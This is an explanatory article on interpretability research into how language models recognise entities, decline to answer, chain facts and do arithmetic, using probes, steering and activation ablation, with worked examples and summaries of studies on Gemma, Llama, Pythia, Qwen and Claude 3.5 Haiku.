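Training data can show what a model had available to recall, but not how it answers a question. Researchers who have the model's weights can study this more directly by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. They look for signs that the model recognises a subject or has worked out an intermediate result.

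### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for signs of recognition, they might record the activations for subjects the model can recall facts about and subjects it can't, train the probe on some of these recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the average activations for one group of questions from the average for another.

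Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for known subjects and (1, 5) for unknown ones. Subtracting the unknown average from the known one gives (3, −4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction *r* = (0.6, −0.8). Activations of (2, 3) are at 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.2 along *r*. The known and unknown averages are at 1.6 and −3.4, so (2, 3) is slightly closer to the unknown group.

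A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, the information may be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A linear probe may also miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more complex probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones did.

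To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, by changing the activations *h* while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. They can add the direction or remove it:

adding: *h*′ = *h* + *αr*

removing: *h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*

Here *α* sets the strength, and *r* · *h* is the position along the direction. In the example, removal changes (2, 3) to (2.72, 2.04), whose position along the direction is zero. Adding a direction, often called steering, shows that later layers can respond to it, though perhaps only at strengths that never occur in normal use. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model was relying on it.

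Probes and interventions can give different results. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary regression probes could read a quantity from a small network's activations, but that changing the activations along the probes' directions did not affect the output as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that mattered only to a probe with features that mattered to both the probe and the model. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

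### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

Researchers analysed language models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown names, across all four categories of names. For example, the first was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the second on the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

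Ferrando and colleagues then intervened in the version of Gemma trained as an assistant. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

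The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, so this result is weak evidence about normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines the same two directions and treats steering and the model's own mechanism as separate questions. But Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the assistant normally used that direction. They had found the direction in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

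The directions also affected recall. When Gemma answers a question about a name, certain units of its attention mechanism, called heads, copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to a known name, which would make its facts harder to retrieve.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for a direction whose activity differed between correct and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma model was also active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". This direction would rank a correct answer and a wrong one in the right order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

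### A default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such signals interact in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often matching a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they mapped which features affected which others, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

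When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of him. Features for declining to answer seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress the refusal, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated those features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

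This mechanism could explain why models invent facts about half-familiar names. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised him, and they inhibited the refusal even though Haiku did not know the answer. Haiku declined to answer once the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough. It declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

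This account of the network is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe come from those prompts.

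*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that familiar subjects are a problem. It distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from false answers with no such basis. Researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that had produced baseless answers. The models then declined only 28% of new questions of the kind that led to false answers based on real associations. Training on that kind of question instead raised the figure only to 33%. The activations for these false answers varied too much from subject to subject for the models to learn a general rule.

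### Retreating to a safer answer

A model that lacks a fact could give a less specific answer instead of declining to answer. If it does not know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria, it could say he was born in Australia. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers named the move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as they can be without going beyond what they know.

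The researchers used Pythia, a family of pretrained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. They took facts of eight types, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, and replaced the real names with made-up ones. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name in their sample appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, while the median made-up name appeared at most twice.

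A probe on the activations at the end of a name could distinguish real names from made-up ones. It scored above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second probe, on the activations just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific or general. But the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, even about made-up names. When the researchers supplied the candidate answers, larger models still assigned higher probability to false specific answers than to true general ones, while smaller models did the opposite.

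Pythia models have no post-training, so nobody had trained them to be cautious. The result fits the theory of why pretrained models guess. But Srinivas and colleagues did not change any activations, so it does not show that the recognition signal has no effect. The first probe may also have picked up differences in style, since another AI model wrote the made-up names.

### Directions for declining

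In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) changed activations in two small assistants, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs and tested the resulting direction on 128 others.

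Adding the direction in Qwen's middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no clear effect. A direction calculated from unmatched questions, with real and fictional subjects taken from different datasets, had a smaller effect and probably also captured differences in topic and style.

Itai and colleagues found directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests in the same way, then measured the similarity of each pair of directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

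| Reasons for declining | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and harmful requests | 0.19 |
| Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions | 0.16 |
| Ambiguous questions and harmful requests | 0.09 |

In a model of this size, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 from zero. The three directions therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but are mostly distinct. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a stronger overlap, with both types of refusal sharing a dominant direction.

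The overlap makes the interventions harder to interpret. Itai and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request direction while Qwen answered a question about a made-up film character. Qwen had written in its chain of thought that it did not recall the character, but after the subtraction it invented an actress who had played her. A direction can therefore change how often a model declines to answer without representing what the model knows, because it may act on a general tendency to refuse.

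### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for reasoning steps that Haiku does not write down. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Haiku could have remembered a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

The map contained both the two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features active, but Haiku no longer answered with a capital.

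In the strongest test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This change would not be expected from a model that had only matched the sentence to a stored answer. The experiment shows that Haiku can combine stored facts, but not that it can do without them, because it still had to recall the capital.

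*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often fail two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. In some cases, the network finds the answer to the first step, but later layers do not use it.

Haiku also used an intermediate step that it did not write down in a medical example. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against using it as a reason to trust medical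 answers.

### Mental addition

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could store every answer. Haiku seems to calculate them instead. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. Haiku did not carry a digit, although the explanation it gave when asked included that step.

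The last-digit features work like a memorised addition table, and Haiku also used them outside explicit sums. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku's predicted year changed to 1998.

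Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but features that respond to the longer expression led it to multiply the 9 by 3, and it answered 27. This is hard to explain as recall of whole answers and better fits the definition of reasoning, although part of the procedure is a table Haiku has memorised.

### One direction for reasoning

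In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a general signal that separates reasoning from recall in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their reasoning questions included school mathematics, and their memory questions included obscure facts from PopQA. They also used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each one needed.

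Subtracting the models' average activations on memory questions from those on reasoning questions gave a direction that separated the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats. Questions that GPT-4o rated higher also tended to lie further along this direction, with a correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Programming exercises, which need both recall and reasoning, lay near the boundary between the two groups.

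Hong and colleagues then added the direction on reasoning questions and subtracted it on memory questions. The table gives accuracy on four of their six sets of questions, before and after the change.

| Pretrained model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
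| Mistral 7B | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. The researchers had chosen the strength of each change using separate questions, so they could avoid harmful settings, which makes the lack of losses less surprising. Many of the gains were small, especially on PopQA and GSM8K.

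Another test used 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side of the boundary from GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the side that matched the label raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy couldn't have fallen, since every answer had been wrong, and some random changes might also have corrected a few answers.

GSM-Symbolic fills GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Comparing the two sets is more informative because they have the same subject and format. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and could still answer them from memory.

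### Does the direction stay fixed?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) describes a method for using such a direction during reinforcement learning. The method calculates the direction once, before training starts, and then uses it to judge whether the model's responses lean towards reasoning or recall. It keeps the direction fixed because training penalises large changes to the model, which should preserve the overall layout of its activations.

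In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this assumption on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the activations. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, the best direction was almost as accurate, at 99.5%, but it was a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, averaged over the layers, was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

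This suggests that a direction found before training can become a poor guide to the trained model. Nabi did not test whether the method in *Reasoning or Memorization?* still improves training. It might, since an imperfect signal can be useful. The trained version also came from another developer, so some of the change may come from other differences between the two models.

### Topic, format and memory

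Nabi's most important result may be a control, in which a simple program distinguished the mathematics problems from the factual questions with 96% accuracy using only how often words appeared in each question. A direction inside the network that separates such groups could represent reasoning, but it could also represent mathematics or the style of a word problem.

Hong and colleagues' direction is harder to dismiss, because it worked across subjects and adding it changed the models' accuracy. But the change in accuracy does not show what the direction represents. Adding it might make a model treat a question as a calculation and write out more of its working, which would improve accuracy without switching the model from memory to reasoning.

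The labels describe the questions, and a model may answer a "reasoning" question from memory or reason about a "memory" question. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had classed a question about the speed of a sound wave as a memory question. Llama tried to derive the answer and got it wrong, but answered correctly after the researchers moved its activations towards recall.

In *Generalization or Memorization*, Zhang (2025) tried to label the model's behaviour as well as the question, sampling up to 50 answers to each prompt. He counted the model as memorising if it gave nearly identical answers to a prompt meant to trigger recall, such as a famous quotation, and as generalising if it gave varied answers to a prompt that called for reasoning. This method leaves out cases where a model reasons reliably enough to give nearly identical answers.

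Matched questions would be a fairer test. Researchers could train a model on the answers to a random half of a set of long multiplications, then look for a direction in its activations that separates the problems it has memorised from those it has to work out. The two halves would have the same topic and format, so a probe could not succeed by detecting either.

Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main exception, dates from 2024 and does not write a long chain of thought before answering. Current reasoning models can spread a calculation over thousands of written tokens, so a direction measured at the end of the prompt may reveal little about how they reach an answer.

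Recall and reasoning may not be cleanly separate even in a small model. Haiku's method of addition, for example, needed both a memorised table and an estimate of the total.
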